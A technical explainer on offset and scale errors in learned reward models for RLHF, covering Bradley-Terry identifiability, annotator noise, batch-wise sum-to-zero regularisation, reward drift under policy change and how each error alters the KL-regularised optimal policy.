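# Offset and scale errors in learned reward signals: effects, diagnosis and correction

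## What reward scores mean and the two ways they can be distorted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to track how good the response is. Language model developers use reward models when human judgement would be too slow or too expensive. They use them mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well, but also to choose among drafts and filter training data. The score has no natural unit, so a response that scores 3.2 may be excellent or poor, and a one-point gap between two responses may reflect a slight preference or a strong one.

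A learned score can be wrong in two simple ways. An offset error adds an amount b to the true score. A scale error multiplies the true score by a positive factor a, which stretches the gaps between responses if a is above 1 and compresses them if a is below 1. How much either error matters depends on how the scores are used, so a reward model whose offset makes it unusable for one task may still work well for another.

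### From choices to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another AI model, sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that comparisons are used because labellers often find it hard to assign a score directly.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from its original form, in which every item has a hidden strength p above zero and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number, the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x becomes

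P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Read backwards, the formula gives the score gap a meaning: it is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks the first response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, interprets its reward differences in just this way. To fit the network, developers minimise the average of

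−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

over a dataset of pairs, where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r the one the annotator rejected. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

Suppose one prompt has exactly three possible responses, A, B and C, with true scores 0, 1 and 2, and the language model starts out equally likely to give each. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators choose B over A 73 per cent of the time, because σ(1) = 0.73. They choose C over B equally often, and C over A 88 per cent of the time.

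### Two ways to use a score

In RLHF the language model appears as a policy, π(y|x), which is just the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Training pushes the policy towards high scores but charges it for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before reward optimisation. For each prompt the objective to maximise is

J(π) = (average of r(x,y) over y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

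KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The weight β is the KL coefficient. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

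This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. First take −β outside the average:

J(π) = −β · average of ( log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β ).

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into a single logarithm, that of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The divisor would be a probability distribution over responses if only it summed to 1. Let Z(x) be its actual sum over all responses, and define

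π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Putting π* into the logarithm leaves a remainder, log Z(x), that has nothing to do with π, so the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two arguments coincide. The best policy is therefore π* itself, which one usually writes without the normalising constant:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

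The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the example, with β = 1, the three responses start at one third each and receive weights of 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which normalise to probabilities of 9 per cent for A, 24 per cent for B and 67 per cent for C. An actual training run only approaches this optimum, and how it does so depends on the algorithm. But the score enters the formula only through the ratio r/β, so a stretched score acts like a smaller penalty weight (the effective KL coefficient).

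Best-of-n sampling is much cruder. One draws n responses y₁, …, y_n to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps

the response y_i with the largest r(x,y_i).

Lambert stresses that this does not change the language model, since the selection happens after the model has written its drafts. The formula contains no β and no exponential, and the selection depends only on which draft has the highest score.

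### Offset and scale, in six cases

A learned reward score can be written as a·r + b, where r is the true score, a is the scale and b is the offset. A perfect reward model has a = 1 and b = 0. In a faulty one, a or b can each be wrong in three ways, which gives six cases. The error may be the same for every input (a global error), change with the prompt but not with the response (a prompt-level error), or differ between responses to one prompt (a response-dependent error).

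| Error | Learned score | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Global offset | r + b | A developer adds one constant so that human-written demonstrations average zero |
| Prompt-level offset | r + b(x) | Every response to one question scores three points too high |
| Response-dependent offset | r + b(x,y) | Each extra hundred tokens of length earns a point |
| Global scale error | a·r | Someone leaves a factor of 0.1 out of the score, and all gaps come out ten times too large |
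| Prompt-level scale error | a(x)·r | Gaps shrink by half on prompts where annotators choose less consistently |
| Response-dependent scale error | a(x,y)·r | The score flattens out near the top of its range |

The InstructGPT developers introduced a global offset when they added a bias to their reward model so that labeller demonstrations had a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began. This choice of zero point becomes an error only if a reader takes zero to mean something else, such as "barely acceptable".

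*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) represents the prompt-level offset as r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x), where c can be any function of the prompt alone. It considers developers who use reward scores to select training data from a pool that spans many prompts. In that pool, c(x) raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount.

Length is the standard example of an offset that differs between responses. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) list it with sycophancy and style among the unintended features that reward models learn. In one experiment, they also created such an offset deliberately, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the score for every hundred tokens to discourage long answers.

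A global scale error can arise from a slip of bookkeeping. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy still contains a reward, which one can read off as

β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Differences in this quantity give the Bradley-Terry probabilities fitted in training only if the factor β is included. For a model trained with β = 0.1, using the log-ratio alone makes every gap ten times too large.

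A prompt-level scale error can arise when annotators find one prompt harder to judge than others. Suppose two responses to that prompt differ by 2 points, but annotators choose between them as if they differed by 1. They then pick the better response 73 per cent of the time instead of 88 per cent, and a reward model that fits these choices faithfully will report a gap of 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model of this error, with a separate positive scale for each prompt.

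Saturation is a scale error that varies with the response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a solution is correct. In one version, the network averages its raw outputs and passes the average through the logistic function to get a probability. Raw averages of 0 and 2 become 0.50 and 0.88, a gap of 0.38, while raw averages of 4 and 6 become 0.982 and 0.998, a gap of less than 0.02. The second gap is less than a twentieth of the first, although the raw difference is two points in both cases. If the raw average is the true score, the factor a is smallest for the best responses.

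When the distortion depends on the response, scale errors and offsets overlap, because any scaled score a(x,y)·r equals r plus an offset of (a(x,y) − 1)·r. It is sensible to call the distortion a scale error when it depends on the score itself, as saturation does, and an offset when it depends on something else about the response, such as its length. This distinction matters because a length bonus can change which of two responses scores higher, while saturation cannot if the distorted score still rises with the original.

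Scaling scores also changes their average. Doubling 0, 1 and 2 raises the average by 1, while doubling 5, 6 and 7 raises it by 6, although the gaps between neighboring scores grow from 1 to 2 in both cases. It is clearer to use "scale" only for changes in the gaps and to count any shift in a prompt's average score as offset.

Here are the example's true scores with four distortions:

| Version | A | B | C | Error |
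|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Add 5 to all | 5 | 6 | 7 | Offset, the same for every response |
| Double all | 0 | 2 | 4 | Scale error, a = 2 |
| Halve all | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Scale error, a = 0.5 |
| Add 1.5 to B only | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | Response-dependent offset |

It is impossible to tell from one prompt whether the added 5 applies to every prompt or only to this one. Finding out requires a second prompt and a different kind of data.

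### Why comparisons cannot fix the level

Add any function b(x) of the prompt to the score and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula:

σ((r(x,y₁) + b(x)) − (r(x,y₂) + b(x))) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

The added terms cancel, so the probability of each comparison's outcome and the training loss stay the same. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't reveal the offset. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent. In the example, the scores 5, 6 and 7 fit annotators' choices among A, B and C just as well as 0, 1 and 2.

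Wu and colleagues infer from this that ordinary preference data don't determine the order of two responses to different prompts. Suppose a response D to a second prompt has a true score of 1.5, half a point below C's score of 2. Adding 3 to every score on the second prompt raises D to 4.5, well above C, but the new reward model fits the annotators' choices exactly as well as the old one did. They conclude that one should avoid comparing responses across prompts altogether.

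Textbooks have started to warn against treating reward scores as absolute measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single Bradley-Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that using it for safety gating or to route queries between models requires a further calibration step.

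Whether the ambiguity is a defect depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers all the reward functions that would fit the data equally well even if the data were infinite. If they all lead to the same result in a given application, the ambiguity is harmless there. Otherwise, no amount of the same kind of data would be enough for that application.

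Collecting different data can help determine the prompts' offsets. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to responses to the same prompt. If an annotator compares C with D directly, the two prompts' offsets no longer cancel, and enough comparisons of this kind leave only one constant, shared by all prompts, undetermined. *WildReward* (2026) fits its reward model to levels of user satisfaction instead of comparisons, using one scale for all conversations.

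Both remedies assume that reward levels can be meaningfully compared across prompts, but it is not obvious what makes a decent poem better or worse than a correct sum. Satisfaction ratings allow such a comparison only in terms of satisfaction, and a developer who cares about something else may want different levels.

### Why scale needs a convention

Comparisons do carry information about scale, but only because annotators are inconsistent. Suppose that an annotator judges each response by its true score plus some random noise, and picks whichever total is higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) with spread τ, the difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution, and

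P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) / τ).

With τ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. If all the scores and τ are doubled, the ratio does not change, and neither does any choice probability. When annotators pick C over A 88 per cent of the time, the score gap may be 2 with noise of spread 1, or 4 with noise of spread 2, and we cannot tell which from their choices.

The usual response is to fix the spread and then ignore it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets τ to 1 "for simplicity", while Sun and colleagues note that the spread can be absorbed into the scores. Both are valid ways to choose the unit for the scores. The same problem arises in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers players' rewards from their behaviour in games. Rewards and randomness scaled up together explain the same behaviour, and a wrong guess about the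 randomness systematically biases the scale of the inferred rewards.

Comparisons would reveal less about the reward if annotators never made mistakes. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons with a known noise level reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only their order, so multiplying the reward by any positive number would leave the comparisons unchanged. If an annotator always picks C over A, for example, this shows that C is better but not by how much. They add that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which is a limitation because nobody knows that form for human annotators.

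Sun and colleagues consider Gaussian noise as an alternative to logistic noise, and this choice can change the relative sizes of the reward gaps inferred from choice rates. For example, choice rates of 73 and 98 per cent correspond to gaps of 1 and 4 under the logistic model, but to gaps of about 0.62 and 2.10 if the difference in noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The larger gap is 4 times the smaller under the logistic model and about 3.4 times under the Gaussian, so no change of unit converts one pair of gaps into the other. The two models nearly agree up to a constant factor for moderate preferences, but for very strong ones the choice of noise model affects how large a gap appears to be.

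Rewards are even harder to recover from preferences when the noise can vary between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own average reward and spread. It proves that preferences alone cannot determine the offset of the rewards or the common scale of the rewards and spreads. The paper's solution is again to add absolute judgements. If we also know how likely each response is to clear two fixed quality thresholds, we can determine both its average reward and its spread.

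*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* finds that when the scale varies only by prompt, known margins stated in fixed reward units can sometimes determine it, but a single comparison between two distinct responses never can. Most prompts in the paper's training data have only one distinct pair, and on those prompts a small reward gap between the two responses can't be distinguished from an inconsistent annotator.

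The true scale therefore depends on whose choices define it. One workable convention is to name a group of annotators and set τ = 1 for that group. True score gaps are then the log odds of the group's choices, and a scale error is any stretching or compression of those gaps. The scores 0, 1 and 2 in the example follow this convention for annotators who pick C over A 88 per cent of the time. Experts might pick C over A 98 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 4. A reward model whose scores for A and C differ by 2 has no scale error relative to the first group, but it halves the gap defined by the experts' choices.

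## How offset and scale errors arise in training

Offset and scale errors can enter when developers choose what to ask annotators, when they collect labels, when they train the reward model on those labels, and when they use its scores to train a policy.

### Comparisons or ratings

Annotators can compare two responses or rate each response separately. With comparisons, developers minimise the pairwise loss given earlier,

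−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)).

For n responses to one prompt with ratings h₁, …, h_n, they can instead minimise the squared error

(1/n) Σ (r(x,y_j) − h_j)².

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error into two parts. Let e_j be the error on response j (its score minus its rating), and let a bar mark an average over the prompt's responses. Then

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

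The first term depends only on errors in the score gaps between responses. The second, which the pairwise loss lacks, is the squared distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating, so regression pulls each prompt's mean score towards its mean rating.

Responses A and C from the earlier example have true scores of 0 and 2. Suppose 88 per cent of annotators choose C over A, and raters score the two responses at exactly 0 and 2.

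| Learned scores for A and C | Error | Average pairwise loss | Squared error from gaps | Squared error from level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | None | 0.365 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 7 | Offset of 5 | 0.365 | 0 | 25 |
| −1 and 3 | Gap doubled | 0.495 | 1 | 0 |

The pairwise and regression losses both penalise the doubled gap, but only regression penalises the offset. A training step on the pairwise loss pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal force. But all prompts share the same network weights, so a step for one prompt also moves the scores on others, and the pairwise loss does not correct the offsets that build up.

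Regression produces rewards at the right level only if the ratings are at the right level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski find that differences between prompts account for 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, but for almost none in its successor, HelpSteer2. A network can learn little from ratings like those in HelpSteer2 about which prompts have better responses, although training on prompt means can still improve selection across prompts.

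Sun and colleagues propose a classifier that takes a single response and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its score has a natural zero, where winning and losing are equally likely. But if annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, half of the responses in each prompt's comparisons win, so the average score is near zero for every prompt, whether its responses are all excellent or all poor.

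### Annotators with different slopes and offsets

People also use the same rating scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the rating that annotator j gives to response i as

s_ji = α_j · r̂_i + β_j + noise,

where r̂_i is the score from a reward model shared by all annotators. The slope α_j is the number of rating points that annotator j adds for each point of reward, and the offset β_j is the rating that j gives to a response with a reward of zero.

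Raj fitted a slope and an offset for 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset with ratings from 0 to 100. A single slope and offset for everyone predicted held-out ratings with a root-mean-square error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.7, although the fits were unreliable for people with few ratings. Pulling each person's slope and offset towards the average, most strongly for those with the fewest ratings, reduced the error to 23.3, 8.6 per cent below the single fit.

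Most of the improvement seems to come from the offsets. Part of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information, and the slopes contributed less. The correction left pairwise accuracy unchanged at 68.3 per cent, because an offset and a positive slope cannot change which of two responses one person ranks higher.

An annotator's offset cancels in comparisons, because the same person judges both responses, but it remains in ratings. If one strict person rates all the responses to a prompt, the whole prompt gets a negative offset. If a different person rates each response, as in HelpSteer, only the response the strict person rated gets one.

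Differences in slope between annotators also affect comparisons. Suppose half of the annotators behave as if every gap were half its true size, and the other half as if it were one and a half times its true size. On a pair with a true gap of 2, the two halves choose the better response 73 and 95 per cent of the time. The pooled rate is 84 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.67. A true gap of 4 shrinks to 2.74. Although the average slope is 1, pooling the choices compresses the gaps, especially the large ones.

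Annotators' consistency can also vary with the prompt, and ignoring this causes the prompt-level scale error described earlier. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) accounts for the variation by multiplying the reward by a function that reflects the annotator's rationality or expertise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets consistency vary with context.

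### Wrong labels

Some labels are simply mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) regards such errors as inevitable in real preference data, where they appear as flipped choices. If a fraction ε of the labels flip at random, a response that annotators prefer with probability p wins in the data with probability

q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p).

The probability p that C is preferred to A is 0.88. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the probability that the label favours C is q = 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804. The log odds fall from log(0.88/0.12) = 1.99 to log(0.804/0.196) = 1.41, so a reward model that fits these labels perfectly learns a gap about 70 per cent as large as the true one.

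The same flips shrink other gaps by different proportions. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.78, and no gap, however large, can come out above log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The shrunken gaps are also inconsistent with each other. If the true gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1, the labels imply 0.78 for each, or 1.55 in total before rounding, but they imply about 1.4 for the gap from A to C. No set of scores for A, B and C can match all three gaps, so the network can only approximate them.

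Annotators who are less sensitive to quality shrink every gap between scores by the same factor, so a single multiplication can repair the scores, which is not possible after random flips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates these annotators with a temperature that works like the noise spread τ. Doubling the temperature halves every gap, and multiplying the scores by 2 would restore the gaps.

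Real annotators may produce both kinds of noise. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models varying annotator commitment in two ways. In one, the annotator labels some pairs at random, and in the other, each annotator has a personal temperature. Labelling 20 per cent of pairs at random has the same effect as flipping 10 per cent of the labels, since half of the random labels are correct by chance.

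### Gaps that grow during training

Noisy labels compress the reward gaps between responses, but long training can stretch them. If Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's, the pairwise loss pushes Δ up with a gradient of size 1 − σ(Δ). This is 0.12 when Δ is 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* explains, the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. But it never reaches zero, so increasing Δ always lowers the loss on a single label.

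Disagreement between annotators would normally stop this growth. If 88 out of 100 annotators choose C over A, widening the gap beyond 2 increases the loss on the 12 dissenting labels more than it reduces the loss on the other 88. However, Sun and colleagues point out that datasets for reward models typically compare each response with another only once. If the network can order every training pair as labelled, the data are separable, and no finite gap minimises the loss. If training could adjust one gap directly, it would grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, increasing by about 0.7 each time the number of steps doubled.

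A network that fits every label will also give the flipped pairs large gaps in the wrong direction, so memorising the labels does not cancel the effect of noise.

The stretching can also be uneven. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) shows that the size of a training update depends on both the prediction error and the distance between the network's representations of the two responses. If only the final linear layer is trained, doubling that distance makes the reward gap change four times as much in one step. Two responses with very different representations may therefore end up with a large reward gap even if annotators only slightly prefer one.

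Large gaps are also the hardest to estimate. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound in which a small error in a choice probability p produces an error in the gap about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. Raising an estimate of p from 50 to 51 per cent changes the gap by 0.04, but raising it from 98 to 99 per cent changes the gap by 0.70.

One remedy is to penalize extreme confidence. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) does this with a KL penalty and proves that the best-fitting preference probability then lies strictly between 0 and 1.

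### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace the growth of gaps to a particular part of the network. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a weight vector W with the final hidden state h(x,y), the network's internal representation of the prompt and response:

r(x,y) = ‖W‖ · ‖h(x,y)‖ · cos ψ,

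where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. In their experiments the length of W stayed close to its initial value of 1, so the growth had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses increased during training and varied more and more between pairs. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in the lengths of hidden states is the main reason why reward models improve on their training data while stalling or getting worse on new prompts and responses.

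Their remedy adds a penalty to the pairwise loss. For a batch B of comparisons, the total loss is

L = L_pairwise + λ · ( (1/(2|B|)) Σ (r(x_i,y_c,i) + r(x_i,y_r,i)) )².

The large bracket contains the average of all the scores in the batch, so the penalty is λ times the squared batch mean.

The penalty on the squared batch mean acts directly on the offset, although Hong and colleagues present it as a restraint on extreme scores. A batch with scores of −1 and 1 incurs no penalty, and neither does one with scores of −100 and 100, because both have a mean of zero. If m is the batch mean, the penalty pushes every score by the same amount, λm/|B|, which leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. The paper instead gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would match a penalty on the squares of the individual scores.

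The penalty has little direct effect on prompt-level offsets. Offsets of 3 on one prompt and −3 on another cancel if both prompts are in the same batch. Over random batches, the expected squared batch mean is μ² + s²/|B|, where μ is the overall mean score, s² is the variance of the pairs' mean scores, and |B| is the number of pairs in the batch. Prompt-level offsets add to s², but with 128 pairs in a batch their contribution is small.

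The penalty can affect scale only indirectly, through the weights that all scores share. Hong and colleagues find that the lengths of hidden states vary less when the penalty is used. Average scores during later policy training also give some indication of its effect. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, these ran from about 1 to 3 without the penalty and from about −0.75 to 1 with it, so the level changed much more than the range. With 8 billion parameters, they ran from about −11 to −5 without it and from −1 to 1 with it. The range shrank too in this case, but another team had trained and published the model without the penalty, so other differences in training may have contributed.

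To measure accuracy, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. They then measured how well each new reward model's rankings agreed with ArmoRM's, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B:

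| Training loss | New prompts | Responses from new models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise with sum-to-zero penalty | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |
| Hinge (no benefit from gaps above a fixed margin) | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Normalised (gap divided by the size of the two scores) | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |

The penalty gave a similar improvement with Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.609 to 0.631 when both prompts and response models were new, but almost none with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The hinge and normalised losses act on scale much more directly, but normalising was worse than the plain pairwise loss throughout. The hinge loss helped slightly with the Llama models but not with the Qwen models on responses from new models. Limiting the growth of gaps therefore probably does not fully explain the penalty's benefit.

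On RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups comparisons by difficulty, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8 to 55.7 per cent but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4 to 81.9 per cent. Overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 70.1 per cent before and 70.0 per cent after.

Hong and colleagues also trained a small language model against each of the two 8-billion-parameter reward models. With the reward model trained using the penalty, the language model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 9.02 per cent, up from 8.41. The paper reports this rise of 0.6 percentage points as a 7 per cent gain. Average response length fell from 2,180 to 1,337. Better-centred scores cannot explain these changes, because the training algorithm, RLOO, subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which cancels both global and prompt-level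 offsets. The two reward models must therefore have differed in the gaps between their scores or in how they ranked responses.

### Drift as the policy changes

A reward model's errors can grow after its own training ends, because the policy's responses change. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that a reward model usually cannot represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, training finds only the best approximation for the responses in its data, which come from the starting policy. Once the policy changes, a different approximation would generally fit its responses better.

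A small example shows how both errors can appear. Suppose a response's true score depends on one feature z and equals 2z − z²/2, but the reward model can learn only straight lines. If the starting policy's responses all have z close to 0, the reward model learns a score of about 2z. When the policy moves to z = 1, the learned score is 2 and the true score is 1.5, an offset of 0.5 points. Near z = 1, the learned score rises by 2 per unit of z and the true score by about 1, so the learned score differences between similar responses are about twice their true size. At z = 2, the offset has grown to 2 points, and raising z further makes responses worse while their learned scores keep rising. This is no longer a scale error, because a scale factor must be positive.

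Ackermann and colleagues describe the same pattern in RLHF, where scores keep increasing while quality as people judge it stagnates or falls. They correct for it by retraining the reward model on the original comparisons at intervals. Each comparison receives the weight

w = π(y_c|x) · π(y_r|x) / (π₁(y_c|x) · π₁(y_r|x)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ the starting policy, so pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce count for more. This led to better policies than standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task, without any new labels, which suggests that the mismatch does real harm.

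Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how large the average offset on the new policy's responses can become. If r̂ is the learned score and r the true one, both between 0 and 1, then

|average of (r̂ − r) on the new responses| ≤ C · √L_train,

where L_train is the mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution. The factor C is 1 if the new responses follow that distribution and grows as they move away from it. Suppose a policy ends up producing only responses that made up 1 per cent of the training distribution, in the same proportions as before. C is then 10, and a root-mean-square error of 0.05 in training allows an average offset of up to 0.5. This is a worst case, as positive and negative errors may cancel. Developers also cannot normally calculate L_train from comparisons, because it requires the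 true scores.

Drift can also change rankings. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the plain Qwen2.5-3B reward model's agreement with ArmoRM on new prompts fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from four language models absent from its training data. An offset shared by all responses to a prompt, or a positive scale factor, would not have changed the rankings, so some of the new error must have differed between responses to the same prompt.

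Lamparth and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores can depend more strongly on a feature such as length in one set of responses than in another, and that a trained policy produces different responses from those developers used for testing. An offset or slope measured before policy training may therefore be wrong by the end of it.

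## What each error does to KL-regularised training

KL-regularised training moves a policy from the reference policy towards the optimum derived earlier,

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

An error in the reward can change this optimum, and it can also make training slower or noisier. These effects need separate treatment because an offset shared by all responses to a prompt does not change the optimum but can still disturb training.

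### How errors change the optimum

Suppose a reward model adds b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x. The weight of response y, before normalisation, becomes

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) + b(x))/β) = exp(b(x)/β) · π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The factor exp(b(x)/β) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it also multiplies the normalising sum Z(x) and cancels. Since b(x) can be any function of the prompt, the proof covers both global offsets and offsets that vary by prompt.

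A scale error also enters the exponent, but it does not cancel:

exp(a · r(x,y)/β) = exp(r(x,y)/(β/a)).

Training on scores multiplied by a therefore has the same optimum as training on the true scores with an effective KL coefficient of β/a instead of β. Doubling the scores halves this coefficient. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still lead to different policies.

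For the example with responses A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policies are:

| Learned scores | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (true scores) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 5, 6, 7 (5 added to all) | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.58 |
| 0, 2, 4 (doubled) | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.85 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 (halved) | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
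| 0, 2.5, 2 (1.5 added to B) | 0.05, 0.59, 0.36 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The reference policy has an average true score of 1.

Doubling the scores improves the result here because the doubled scores still rank the responses correctly, so moving further from the reference policy always helps. But real reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference, and the doubled scores lead to more than twice the divergence that the developer's β was meant to allow. Subtracting the KL divergence from the average true score, as the objective does at β = 1, gives the highest value, 1.31, for the undistorted scores. The halved scores give 1.24, the doubled scores 1.19 and the bonus for B 1.04.

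Changing β fully corrects a global scale error. If the scores are doubled, setting β = 2 gives exactly the undistorted policy. However, no value of β corrects the bonus for B. As β falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on B, whose true score is 1. As β grows, the policy returns to the reference policy, whose average true score is also 1. Between these extremes, the average is at most 1.31. The KL divergence does not reveal the error either, since it is 0.27 with or without the bonus.

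*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) combines the two effects in one formula. It writes the reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true part, s is a spurious part and α is the weight on the true part. With λ as the KL coefficient, the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref · exp(αq/λ) · exp((1 − α)s/λ).

If s is the same for all responses to a prompt, the last factor cancels and leaves an effective KL coefficient of λ/α. Otherwise, that factor shifts probability towards responses with the spurious feature. The paper gives a two-point example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

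### When a global scale error matters

Developers seldom know the scale factor a, but they often don't need to. If they choose β by trying several values and judging the resulting policies, their choice already accounts for the scale of the scores. If they later replace the reward model but keep the old β, it may not suit the scale of the new scores.

Some developers avoid the risk from a global scale error by adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes as common practice. If the scores double, β must also double to return the divergence to its target, so the error doesn't change the optimum.

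Because changing the scale is equivalent to changing β, experiments on one are also evidence about the other. Wu and colleagues trained policies with KL coefficients from 0.02 to 0.2. Lowering the coefficient from the top of that range to the bottom has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the scores by ten. Larger coefficients gave slightly more reward for a given KL divergence, but a lower final reward.

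In practice the effect may be weaker than the formula suggests. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) kept β at 0.05 for reward models with very different output ranges and found its training runs "quite robust to such variation". This may be because the formula describes the optimum, and a run that stops early may not get close enough to it for a difference in β to show.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large runs have no KL penalty. With β = 0, the optimum is the response with the highest score, whatever the scale, so a global scale error can only affect how training reaches it.

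### Why no single β repairs a prompt-level scale error

If the scale factor a(x) depends on the prompt, each prompt has its own effective KL coefficient, β/a(x). Suppose the reward model doubles the gaps between the responses' true scores on one prompt and halves them on another. With β = 1, the effective coefficients are 0.5 and 2. Raising β to 2 corrects the first coefficient to 1 but raises the second to 4, while lowering β to 0.5 corrects the second but lowers the first to 0.25. No single β corrects both, because the second coefficient is always four times the first.

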